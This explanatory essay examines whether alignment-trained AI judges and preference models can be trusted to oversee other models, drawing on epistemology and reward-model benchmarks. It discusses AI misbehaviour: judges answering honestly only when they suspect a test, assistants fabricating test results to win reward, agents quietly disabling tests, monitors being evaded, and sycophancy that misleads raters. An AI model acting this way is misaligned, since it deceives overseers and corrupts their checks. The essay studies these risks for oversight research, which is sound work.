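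They also point out that a capable model could apply the argument to itself. It would know that people chose its values, and that people often influence one another's values in ways that have nothing to do with truth. It might then discard some of what it had learned, much as a child from a strict religious home might keep doubts private until it was safe to explore them. Training on human feedback wouldn't obviously prevent this, because ordinary raters have no special skill in evaluating such arguments. Dale and Saad aren't confident that copies of a model could evaluate the arguments piece by piece either, because the philosophical questions are too closely connected to separate. They would rather a model changed its values too little than too much, because people can correct an overcautious model later.

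Dale and Saad tentatively propose a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which can act only when most or all of its members agree. In a toy version, developers fine-tune three copies of GPT-4 to reason as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality. (A utilitarian judges acts by their effects on welfare, and a deontologist by duties and rights.) The developers then show the copies fabricated evidence that the belief that early death is bad is merely a product of evolution. They ask the copies to vote on killing a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without telling them that the person is hypothetical. The parliament passes the test if at least one member votes no. The idea is that one argument is unlikely to mislead every member in the same way. But three copies of GPT-4 differ in little except their assigned opinions, so their votes would not be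 very independent. Dale and Saad also suggest varying the members' architecture and training data, which should help more.

### A judge that vouches for its own training

Suppose a developer trains a family of models by one method and asks a judge from the same family to score them. The scores are high, so the developer concludes that the method works. Because the method also produced the judge, the developer concludes that the judge is trustworthy and that the high scores were therefore correct. The developer would reach the same conclusions if the judge gave every model a high score, so the developer has learned nothing about the judge.

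The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid compared this sort of reasoning to finding out whether a man is honest by asking him. *Epistemic Circularity* (Alston, 1986) gives the fullest analysis, with the senses, especially eyesight, as its main example. One could try to show that the senses are reliable by checking a large sample of beliefs based on them and finding that, say, 97% are true, but the checking would itself rely on the senses. To confirm that there was a goldfinch outside the window, somebody has to look at the bird or at a photograph of it.

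Nobody could accept the premises of this argument for the reliability of the senses without already relying on the senses. Alston calls this epistemic circularity. The argument isn't logically circular, because its conclusion isn't one of its premises. He also calls a source of belief "basic" if every otherwise convincing argument for its reliability has to use premises that come from that source.

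Alston claims that such an argument can still justify its conclusion. If people can be justified in believing what they see without first proving that their eyes are reliable, they can justifiably accept the premises and infer the conclusion. But the argument can't persuade anyone who seriously doubts the senses, since that person will also doubt the premises. Alston later became less satisfied with this, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*. If gazing into a crystal ball were reliable, one could establish its reliability in the same way, so the method doesn't help anyone tell good sources from bad ones.

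Jonathan Vogel illustrates the problem with the example of Roxanne, whose reasoning Michael Titelbaum sets out step by step. Roxanne has no evidence that her petrol gauge is reliable, but when it reads "full", she believes that the tank is full. She also believes, correctly, that the gauge reads "full", so she deduces that the reading matches the tank. After doing this many times, she infers that the gauge always matches the tank and is therefore reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Roxanne never checks the tank any other way, so she can't find a mismatch, and her method would give a broken gauge the same perfect record.

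Vogel aimed the example at reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's gauge is in fact reliable, so her reasoning seems justified under reliabilism. Stewart Cohen argues that the problem affects any theory on which people can be justified in trusting a source before they have any justification for thinking it reliable. The natural remedy, requiring evidence of reliability first, soon leads back to circular reasoning, because that evidence has to come from some source, which would need evidence of its own, and people have only a limited number of sources. Under this stricter rule, they would know nothing.

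### Human faculties are in the same position

A defender of AI judges can argue that they shouldn't have to meet a standard that human judgement can't meet. People trust their eyes and memories without independent proof, and we don't usually call them irrational for it.

This is a correct reply to someone who demands complete proof. Alston argues that nobody can fully justify any belief if that means defending every premise, and every premise behind those. But an AI judge isn't a basic source in Alston's sense, as eyesight is. The excuse for trusting eyesight without an outside check is that no such check exists, and that excuse doesn't cover an AI judge. People can plant a fault in a record and see whether the judge finds it, run the code that the judge called safe, or read the transcript themselves.

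Having evidence against a source is also different from having no evidence about it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses one diagnosis on which circular arguments fail when someone already has a reason to think the source unreliable, because that reason also undermines every premise the source supplies. Developers do have such reasons. For example, the monitor in the PyPI case flagged far fewer actions when it could read the acting model's reasoning. More verdicts from the same monitor under the same conditions could not remove that doubt about its reliability.

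Eyesight also has an advantage over Roxanne's gauge because a second look can contradict the first. Developers can check a judge in a similar way by swapping the order of two answers, which often changed GPT-4o's verdict in the study by Liu and colleagues. A judge's verdicts can therefore expose its faults, but they are much less useful for showing that it has none, because a judge with a steady bias would still be consistent.

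The comparison with human faculties would be more apt if models' work became so complex that people could assess it only by using an AI judge. The judge would then be something like a basic source. People would have to rely on its record from earlier work that they could still check, and hope that the record carried over to work they couldn't, which is the reach step.

### How laypeople assess experts

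People face a milder version of this problem whenever they consult a specialist. In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), the epistemologist Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. The novice can look at how well each expert answers the other's arguments, whether other experts agree, what credentials each has, whether either has a stake in the answer, and how often each has been right before.

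Goldman argues that a novice who can't evaluate an expert's claims when they are made can still assess the expert's track record, because some claims become easy to check later. Most people can't calculate when an eclipse will happen, but they can see whether an astronomer predicted it correctly. An AI judge can build a track record in the same way. If it warns that a script will send private files to an outside address, developers can run the script on an isolated machine and see whether it tries to.

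In Goldman's terms, the argument from training treats the training as a credential. A medical licence is good evidence because the examiners knew the answers and failed candidates who didn't. But Bai and colleagues had no answer key against which to check their crowd workers' choices. Training on those choices therefore shows that a model can satisfy people like the crowd workers on matters they were able to assess. That has some value as evidence, but it isn't enough to justify relying on the model as a judge of alignment.

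Goldman is also careful about what agreement between experts adds. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru says, a thousand of them are no better evidence than the guru alone. Let X be the first expert and Y the second. Y's agreement adds nothing if

P(Y agrees | X is right) = P(Y agrees | X is wrong).

A second judge's agreement is evidence that the first is right if the second is somewhat more likely to agree when the first is right than when it is wrong, even if the two aren't wholly independent. Two AI judges with similar training may meet this condition in most cases but fail it where they share a blind spot. A developer who measures only their average agreement won't be able to tell these cases apart.

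### Knowing what people value and reporting it

The best-known debate over what a model's moral knowledge proves began with Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), an online essay about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, all of MIRI, had long argued that aligning a superintelligence would be very hard. In one of Yudkowsky's illustrations, someone asks a wish-granting genie to get their mother out of a burning building, and it throws her out. The wish leaves out most of what the person cares about, such as their mother's survival.

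Barnett claimed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had made a large part of this problem look easier, because it could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person and would do so in plain English when asked. Developers might soon be able to use such a model as an adequate "human value function", which takes a description of an outcome and returns how good it is. Barnett argued that MIRI had treated writing down such a function as a hard problem in its own right, and should now be somewhat more optimistic. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes, or that MIRI had ever expected advanced AI to be ignorant of human values.

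Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would give a thumbs-up. He said the difficulty was getting a value into a system's preferences, which isn't achieved by getting it into the system's predictions. He compared GPT-4's progress to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The bearings might well be part of the machine if anyone could build one, but a lack of good bearings was never what prevented people from building it.

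Soares said GPT-4's answers to ethical questions hadn't surprised him, because in late 2021 or early 2022 he had predicted to people at an AI company that language models would find such questions no harder than others. In his view, the hard part of specifying values is picking out a goal that stays good when a powerful system pursues it to extremes. A mind that contains the concept of what people value will also contain similar concepts, such as what people say they value and what they applaud. Answering everyday dilemmas well doesn't show which of these a system would pursue.

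Bensinger asked what anyone gains by consulting an AI about values when a system could already consult a person. That is a fair challenge if the aim is to give a superintelligence good goals. For oversight, the gain is clear, because models produce far more than people can read. Barnett's claim may therefore matter more for AI judges than for the dispute it came from.

Each side conceded some points. Barnett agreed that nobody had solved the problem of making an AI care about the right things, and admitted that he might have misread some of MIRI's earlier statements. Soares accepted that sufficiently careful people could identify what is worth aiming for, if they were allowed to do it indirectly. He estimated that choosing the goal was less than a fifth of the whole problem, and that most of the rest was how to give an AI any chosen goal. Bensinger said that he and Yudkowsky had not expected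 language ability like GPT-4's so early, and that MIRI's term "value specification" had probably caused needless confusion.

By the end, they mostly agreed that a model can know what ordinary people value, at least in familiar situations, which is most of what the learning step requires. Their remaining disagreement bears more on honesty. Barnett distinguishes a usable value function from mere understanding because an AI that only understands values "might lie to you, or simply stay silent". The function is usable only if the model reports what it knows. GPT-4 generally seemed to do this, but on Yudkowsky's view a system with quite different aims could give the same answers for as long as they served those aims.

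An honest judge needs less than MIRI was asking for. It has to report its findings accurately, but it doesn't have to want a good future for humanity or pursue any goal to extremes. Developers can train directly for accurate reporting when they have ground truth. One participant in the discussion argued that experience corrects a system's false beliefs, because they spoil its predictions, but doesn't correct its bad preferences. Another answered that training can penalize anything developers choose. For a judge, the second participant is right as long as the developers know which verdicts are false. When they don't, training won't penalize the judge for misreporting. This is a practical concern, because researchers have since trained models that cheat while apparently knowing that their users would object.

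In another reply, a commenter imagined a machine that predicts text by simulating the physics of the whole universe. It would answer moral questions just as people do, even though it might contain no concept of value that anyone could find and use as a goal. The commenter concluded that we can learn very little about what is inside GPT-4 from its answers. This hardly matters for a judge on everyday cases, because a perfect prediction of a sensible person's verdict is a sensible verdict. But if a case would fool that person, the machine will predict the person's mistaken verdict.

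Another participant asked how anyone could be so sure that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't share them. If developers can reliably change how a model behaves, that seems to be at least some evidence about what motivates it. The challenge is reasonable, and nobody in the discussion had a test that would settle it.

Soares recalled Yudkowsky's idea that a system unsure whether its goal is what people value or what they give a thumbs-up could construct something that looks good to people but isn't. If they rate it highly, the system learns that its goal is their approval. Developers can use the same kind of case to test a judge.

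### A numerical example

Suppose a developer has a judge and two hypotheses about it. Either it tracks value, so that its verdicts follow what people care about, or it tracks approval, so that its verdicts follow what raters would say. The developer starts by giving each hypothesis a probability of 50%. Bayes' rule says how to update:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | tracks value) / P(evidence | tracks approval).

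Under both hypotheses, the judge should agree with human raters on 95% of ordinary cases. Each agreement therefore multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.95, which is 1, so the probability is still 50% after a thousand agreements.

Now the developer collects cases where raters' approval doesn't match the work's value, such as a polished report that hides a failed experiment, and establishes the correct verdict independently. A judge that tracks value gets 90% of these right, while one that tracks approval gets 30%, since raters would occasionally notice the problem too. Each correct verdict therefore multiplies the odds that the judge tracks value rather than approval by 0.9/0.3, or 3.

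| Evidence | Odds for "tracks value" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Any number of agreements on ordinary cases | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| One correct verdict where value and approval differ | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Two correct verdicts | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Three correct verdicts | 27 to 1 | about 96% |
| Three correct verdicts and one wrong one | about 3.9 to 1 | about 79% |

Three well-chosen cases are stronger evidence than a thousand ordinary ones. A mistake also lowers the odds more than a success raises them, because it multiplies them by 0.1/0.7, or one seventh. These figures assume that the cases are independent. If all three are versions of the same trick, the second and third add almost no evidence, and the probability should stay near 75%.

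Agreement on ordinary cases is still useful evidence. If the rival hypothesis were that the judge knows nothing about human preferences and agrees with raters half the time by chance, ten agreements in a row would favour a knowledgeable judge by about 600 to 1. The fact that a model went through alignment training is likewise good evidence that the judge isn't ignorant. But the same training could have produced either kind of judge, so the developer can't tell from it which kind this is. Which kind it produced depends on what the training data contained, and there are formal limits on how much anyone can learn from comparisons between answers.

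The example so far leaves out honesty. A third hypothesis is that the judge knows what people value but reports it faithfully only when it suspects a test. If it recognises the developer's cases as tests, it will also get 90% of them right. If each hypothesis starts at one third, three correct verdicts reduce "tracks approval" to about 2% and leave the other two at about 49% each. More correct verdicts of this kind will never show which of those two is true. To find out, the developer needs cases that the judge can't tell from ordinary work, or evidence that doesn't come from its answers, such as a study of its internal workings.

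## What preference models learn and how far it generalises

Raters only choose between answers, but a preference model has to give each answer a score. The usual way to turn choices into scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### From choices to scores

In the Bradley–Terry model, every answer has a score r, and the chance that a rater prefers answer a to answer b depends only on the difference between their scores:

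P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

The chance that answer a is preferred to answer b is the logistic function of r(a) − r(b), the difference between their scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the loss that training tries to minimise as log(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen))) for each comparison. This loss is close to zero when the chosen answer scores much higher than the rejected one and grows when the rejected answer scores higher, whether or not the chosen answer is true.

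Suppose raters compare a confident wrong answer about a medicine with a hesitant correct one, and 60% of them choose the wrong one. The best-fitting scores put the wrong answer ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With 100 comparisons, the true lead is probably between 0 and 0.8. With 10,000, the range narrows to between 0.37 and 0.45. More data of the same kind makes the estimate more precise, but the wrong answer stays ahead.

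Using the scores can make the error worse. A judge that picks the higher-scoring answer will choose the wrong one every time, although 40% of the raters got it right. If the developer trains an assistant on the scores, then in theory the training multiplies the odds of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β measures how strongly the training favours high scores. With β at 10, an assistant that began with even odds would favour the wrong answer by 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1.

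A preference model can also do better than its raters, because it learns general patterns in their choices rather than a separate score for each answer. If raters nearly always choose the correct answer on questions they can check, the model may learn that correctness raises the score, and apply this to questions they can't. But this requires the model to be able to tell which answer is correct, and it may also have learned from the same data that a confident tone raises the score.

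### Errors and wants look alike

A 60–40 split can arise because all the raters want the correct answer but a confident tone fools most of them, or because 60% knowingly prefer confident answers. The Bradley–Terry model treats every choice of the lower-scoring answer as random noise, so it fits the same score lead of 0.41 in both cases.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem is very general. They describe a person by a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour π = p(R) and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R.

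For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner maps the reward to the behaviour, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward is. So a rater who picks the confident wrong answer may want the truth and misjudge it, want confidence and choose well, or even want false answers. Watching the rater for longer won't show which, because the result holds even if the observer knows exactly what the rater would do in every situation.

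Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and find that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be. In one, the person wants nothing and would behave the same way regardless. In another, the person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment and never makes a mistake.

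Choosing the simplest explanation can't even distinguish a reward function from its opposite. For any planner p, they define −p by −p(R) = p(−R). The pair (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour as (p, R) because the two minus signs cancel, and adding them barely lengthens a program. Someone who pursues a goal sensibly therefore behaves just like someone who wants the opposite and gets everything backwards.

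Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and others to show that an agent that assumes nothing about the person's rationality can't rule out regret of at least half the maximum possible. Regret is the difference between the best result the agent could have achieved, measured by the person's true reward function, and the result it did achieve.

These results assume that rewards are bounded, that the person chooses among a finite number of actions, and that the programming language is reasonable, because a contrived language could make the sensible explanation the shortest. The claim that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones is only a conjecture. To support it, Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of what people want would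 have to include how strong each such bias is, and why this one seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Yet people constantly work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann say that people can do this because they share "normative assumptions" about what counts as a mistake, which can't come from observing behaviour alone. A defender of the argument from training can reasonably reply that language models are trained on more than choices. Their training data also includes a great deal of writing in which people admit that a confident expert fooled them, or explain why somebody else's decision was foolish, and this writing states many of the assumptions outright. The remaining difficulty is that such judgements vary between cultures, and sometimes with the order of the questions. Developers can also supply an assumption, for example by giving more weight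 to raters who looked up the answer.

### Low error doesn't guarantee good results

Even if a developer solves this problem and the scores are nearly always right, training an assistant on them can still go badly wrong, as Fluri, Lang and colleagues prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). They assume that a true reward function exists and measure a preference model's error as an average over the data. If the average error is low enough, an assistant that maximises the learned score will also do well on the true one. But how low it has to be depends on the data, and for any fixed level of error, some realistic datasets permit a very bad outcome. The common practice of penalising the assistant for straying from its original behaviour doesn't remove the problem in general.

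The trouble comes from answers that are rare in the data. Suppose true scores run from 0 to 1 and the best honest report deserves 0.9. The preference model scores everything correctly except reports with fabricated test results, which deserve 0 but get 1. If one report in 1,000 contains a fabrication, the average error is only 0.001. But training the assistant to get high scores rewards fabrication most, so the assistant soon writes only fabricated reports, and the true value of its work falls from 0.9 to 0. An average error of 0.001 was too high to prevent this, and a dataset with fewer fabrications would need an even lower error.

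The theorem matters less for a judge that only reads finished work, because nothing is searching for the judge's mistakes. It applies once developers train a model on the judge's verdicts. A milder version of the problem arises when they generate many attempts and keep the one the judge rates highest.

Malik and colleagues had 113 preference models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions in mathematics, coding and other subjects. A model's score on their benchmark, RewardBench 2, correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of its picks. They then used 17 preference models for full reinforcement learning, where the benchmark predicted the results poorly. Models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good assistants, and some high scorers hardly helped at all. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy on a benchmark is necessary but not sufficient for good training. According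 to *UXBench Pro* (2026), accuracy on pairs of answers in an earlier benchmark, RMB, correlated only weakly with the quality of later alignment.

Most of the high-scoring preference models that failed had started from a different version of the underlying model than the assistant had. Both versions came from Meta's Llama 3.1 but were trained differently afterwards. This conflicts with the independence step, because a preference model closely related to the assistant may train it best, but a related overseer is more likely to share the assistant's errors. The experiment used one small assistant and measured general performance, so the conflict may be weaker elsewhere.

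### Better answerers are usually better judges

The most favourable evidence for the argument from training is still the finding by Liu and colleagues that models which write better answers also judge answers better, which they call generation-evaluation consistency. They found correlations of 0.84 and 0.97 between models' rankings as writers and as judges, and one of 0.94 on a third set of prompts with a more balanced mix of requests. When they kept the cases on which GPT-4o, the source of the verdicts, contradicted itself, the first two figures fell considerably, to 0.74 and 0.79, but the relationship is still clear.

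Liu and colleagues also compared models' judging ability with people's opinions of their answers. They compiled 2,671 comparisons with fixed verdicts, from GPT-4o in one version and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the other, and measured how well 23 models reproduced those verdicts. They then compared the results with the models' ranks on Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public vote between two models' answers. The correlation was 0.86 using GPT-4o's verdicts and 0.89 using Claude's, so models that judge well tend to write answers that people like. This is stronger evidence than the original comparison, because GPT-4o's verdicts no longer determine both rankings.

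General ability is still the most likely explanation. Liu and colleagues also tried IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys precise instructions that a simple program can check, such as formatting rules. Its scores correlated even more strongly with the public's ranking (0.92), although it doesn't require a model to judge other models' answers. So the correlation between answering and judging doesn't show that alignment training teaches a model to judge.

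There are also exceptions, such as Mistral Small, which ranked 71st on Chatbot Arena but agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts more often than Claude 3.5 Haiku, which ranked 38th. Liu and colleagues warn that developers could train a model specifically as a judge and raise its score without making it any better aligned. This is rather encouraging for oversight because it suggests that developers can improve a judge directly. But it means a model's good conduct and its skill as a judge need separate tests.

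GPT-4o was weak at judging correctness. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 AI judges on several benchmarks, including 350 cases from JudgeBench in which one answer is objectively correct and the other is plausible but wrong. GPT-4o chose correctly 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These cases may be especially hard for it, since *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o wrote 350 of JudgeBench's pairs. Still, agreement with GPT-4o partly reflects similarity to it. An earlier version of GPT-4o came second in the ranking based on GPT-4o's verdicts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first in the ranking based on Claude's.

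### What the base model contributes

Developers make a preference model by training an existing language model, the base model, further on comparisons. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated how much of the base model's values remain after this training. They gave ten leading preference models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score of every possible one-word answer.

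Preference models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "capability", while those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever. An earlier study found the same contrast in two preference models that one developer had trained on the same data. The Llama-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom", and the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love".

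To see what causes the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own preference models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed until about a third of the way through training, then stopped narrowing. A larger dataset helped, but closing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons. Another team's Llama and Gemma models showed a striking gap after more than 630,000, though that team's method deliberately preserves some of the base model's abilities and may have preserved its preferences too.

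So human comparisons pull different models towards the same values, as the learning step requires, but some of each base model's tendencies remain. Preferring "freedom" to "love" isn't a mistake, and probably very few raters compared answers on the subject, so a judge's preference on such questions comes from its base model. Developers can't predict that preference if they know only that the judge learned from human comparisons. The study didn't test whether differences between base models affect verdicts on misconduct, but they could in borderline cases, such as whether an agent should have acted without asking permission. The experiments also covered only two dimensions of value in detail, with one-word answers and small models.

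Written principles don't fully determine what training teaches either. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of a model to follow one value each from the constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude. They then put each copy in situations where two values conflicted and checked how its adherence to 66 values had changed. Similarity between the values' descriptions barely predicted the changes, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the model's internal activity when it applied the values predicted them much better, with a correlation of 0.45. These experiments concern behaviour, but they suggest that developers can't tell from a list of principles what else a model will have learned.

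The same experiments offer some support for the argument from training. The researchers measured which values each model represented as similar, and the results were close across four base models from two families, with an average correlation of 0.84. Different models may therefore learn to represent values in much the same way. That would help with learning, but it would also make a judge from another developer less independent than it appears.

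### Accuracy, consistency and style

RewardBench 2 is a good test of how well preference models judge ordinary answers. Each of its 1,865 items has a prompt and several answers, usually one good and three bad, so guessing would score 25%. The best model in the 2025 results, an eight-billion-parameter preference model from Skywork, averaged 84.1%. It scored 96.7% on safety but only 66.3% on precise instructions, such as answering without using the letter "u". Two general-purpose models acting as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, averaged 79.5% and 76.5%.

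Some of the answer key also comes from AI judges. Malik and colleagues had two language models label answers as factually accurate or inaccurate, kept the answers on which both agreed, and had people check a sample. If both models made the same mistake, it could become a "correct" label. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns of a similar circularity when an AI judge supplies the training reward and developers then evaluate the result with a judge from the same family.

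Another benchmark, RM-Bench, tests for the mistake in the medicine example, where style outweighs correctness. The better-presented answer is the correct one in its easy comparisons and the flawed one in its hard comparisons. In scores collected in *Patterning in Practice* (2026), one large preference model fell from 88.9% on the easy comparisons to 42.1% on the hard ones. Guessing would score 50%, so good presentation was misleading the model. A newer model scored 91.9% and 70.1%. *Patterning in Practice* also describes an attempt to remove the bias from the paper's own model. Its score rose from 42.4% to 52.6% on hard comparisons but fell from 87.6% to 82.0% on easy ones, perhaps because good presentation had been helping it there.

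General-purpose judges have improved quickly, and by early 2026 the best were very good at telling right answers from wrong ones on problems that have a correct answer. In the JudgeBench trial where GPT-4o scored 67%, GPT-5.4 scored 81%, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored about 96%. These scores may be underestimates, because Norman and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning for several models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

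Their agreement with people about which answer is better was lower and much more uniform. On MT-Bench, where experts compared answers to open-ended questions, all 21 judges agreed with the experts between 79% and 85% of the time. Norman and colleagues prefer a measure called Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

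By this measure, the best judge scored 0.51, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The researchers attribute the difference between 85% and 0.51 to chance agreement, but that can't be the whole explanation. If the three verdicts (first answer, second answer or tie) were equally common, chance agreement would be a third, and 85% would give a kappa of about 0.77. The percentages leave out every case that the experts called a tie, but the kappa scores presumably include them. Judges may be bad at recognising ties, which is less worrying than being bad at recognising the better answer.

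A judge's rank also depends heavily on the benchmark, so a developer who chooses one because it agrees with people may get one that is bad at identifying correct answers. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of 21 in matching the experts' preferences on MT-Bench but 20th in identifying correct answers on JudgeBench.

A judge can be consistent without being accurate. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge that Norman and colleagues tested, giving almost exactly the same verdicts on repeat runs. Yet it chose the answer in one particular position about 69% of the time, even though the answers were swapped and an unbiased judge would have split evenly. It also did poorly on JudgeBench. In a much smaller experiment, Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had Llama 3 8B score 300 answers three times each. It gave 97.3% of the answers the same score all three times, but its scores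 had a correlation of only 0.275 with people's. Both judges were small models, and the strongest models in Norman and colleagues' study had much less position bias, so these results are mainly a reason not to rely on repeatability as a test of accuracy.

Preference models have more trouble when the right answer depends on who is asking. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested 24 of them on requests that each called for a particular style. For example, four answers might all define armed robbery, some in terse legal language and others in a chatty way. The best one depends on whether the request is for a precise legal definition or for something to tell teenagers at a safety workshop. The highest accuracy was 49% for picking the best of four answers and 70% for head-to-head comparisons.

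Rewording the requests also often changed the models' rankings. When Zhou and Li expressed each request in three equivalent ways, the best Skywork model ranked the answers identically in 58% of cases. A much larger Qwen model, prompted to rank all four answers at once, was about equally accurate but gave identical rankings in only 16% of cases. These results suggest that a preference model learns a good general sense of what people like but is much less reliable at applying a standard that someone gives it. An alignment judge has to apply such a standard whenever a developer's rules differ from what most people would expect. The results don't measure moral judgement, because language models wrote all the requests and answers, and the answers differ only in style.

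### How rarely the benchmarks include misconduct

Almost none of these tests measure whether a judge can spot the kind of misaligned behaviour that matters most for oversight. Several include safety questions, but these are mostly about how a chatbot should respond to a request.

| Benchmark | What the judge has to decide | Safety items | Misconduct in a record of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | Which of several answers is best | 450 of 1,865 (24%) | No |
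| RM-Bench | Which of two answers is sound | 441 of 1,327 (33%) | No |
| JudgeBench | Which of two answers is correct | None | No |
| RMGAP | Which of four answers suits the request | Some, without harmful requests or refusals | No |
| OSReward | Whether an agent completed its task | Not a category | Records of actions, but judged only for success |

The safety items in RewardBench 2 concern requests related to harmful uses. Each one pairs one answer that declines the request with three that comply, so a preference model could get full marks just by favouring refusals, which makes Skywork's 96.7% less impressive. RM-Bench is a fairer test because its bad answers include needless refusals as well as unsafe advice, according to *FastGuide* (2026). Safety items make up a third of RM-Bench, according to the counts in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026). Unsafe advice is a real form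 of misaligned behaviour, so good results on it are evidence for the learning and recognition steps. But a judge that can recognise bomb-making instructions may still be unable to notice that an agent has quietly disabled a test.

*OSReward* (2026) tests something closer to an overseer's work. It has 27 models read records of agents using computers, including the reasoning and actions at each step, and decide whether the agent succeeded. It reports separately how many real successes a judge accepts and how many real failures it catches, which would be just as useful for measuring how well a judge detects misconduct. But by default the judge sees only the last five steps, and it is asked only whether the agent succeeded. An agent that finished its task by using a password without permission could still be correctly judged successful.

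Earlier results on safety were poor. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 models with human raters on 20 datasets, and agreement on toxicity and safety was among the lowest. On one set of safety ratings, GPT-4o's kappa was −0.24. A judge that noticed nothing relevant would score about zero, so GPT-4o was probably responding to something in the material but drawing different conclusions from the raters. The raters also often disagreed with each other, and a single rater's kappa with the group's combined verdict was only 0.27. Some models refused to rate sensitive material, and the researchers replaced the missing verdicts with random ones. Judges have improved a great deal since 2024, so these figures are weak evidence about current models.

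In the same study, every model agreed more with non-experts than with experts when raters gave graded scores. Bavaresco and colleagues tentatively suggest that non-experts rely more on surface features, which models also pick up easily, while experts apply stricter standards. If that is right, a model judge could agree closely with crowd workers and still miss a fault that only a security engineer would see.

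## Experiments on flattery and leniency in AI judges

Alignment training could bias a judge even while it teaches the judge what people value. Raters like to hear that they are right. If they choose agreeable answers a little too often, a preference model will score agreement more highly, and an assistant trained on those scores will learn to agree. When a developer asks that assistant to judge another model's work, it may agree with whatever the prompt or the work suggests. Researchers have tested most of these steps, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

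### From raters to preference models

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, first examined what human raters prefer. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness comparisons of Bai and colleagues and had GPT-4 describe how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. A statistical model using these features correctly predicted the raters' choices on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a large preference model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of a rater's choice. But no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

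"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also tested the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, using 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception. The model preferred a persuasive answer that agreed with the user to a short correction 95% of the time. This figure overstates the problem, because the correction gave no explanation, while the agreeing answer was the best of 4,096 attempts according to another preference model. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the preference model usually chose it, though on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the agreeing answer 45% of the time. Crowd workers also chose less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They weren't the users who held these beliefs, and they couldn't look anything up, so persuasive writing probably misled them more than flattery did.

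The effect on the assistant was mixed. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but sycophancy was already present when that stage began, so earlier training must have contributed. When the researchers instead used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three forms they measured became less common.

In an early test of judging, Sharma and colleagues also asked five assistants to comment on mathematics solutions, arguments and poems. The assistants were more positive about the same text when the user claimed to have written it or to like it, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it. A developer who tells a judge that the new model seems well behaved risks biasing its judgment in the same way.

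Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model on human approval makes its mistakes harder for people to catch. People had three minutes to check a model's answer about a long story, or ten minutes to check a program. After the model's training, they approved its work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the work was hardly more likely to be correct. In one version of the story task, people accepted 70.2% of wrong answers, up from 46.7% before the training.

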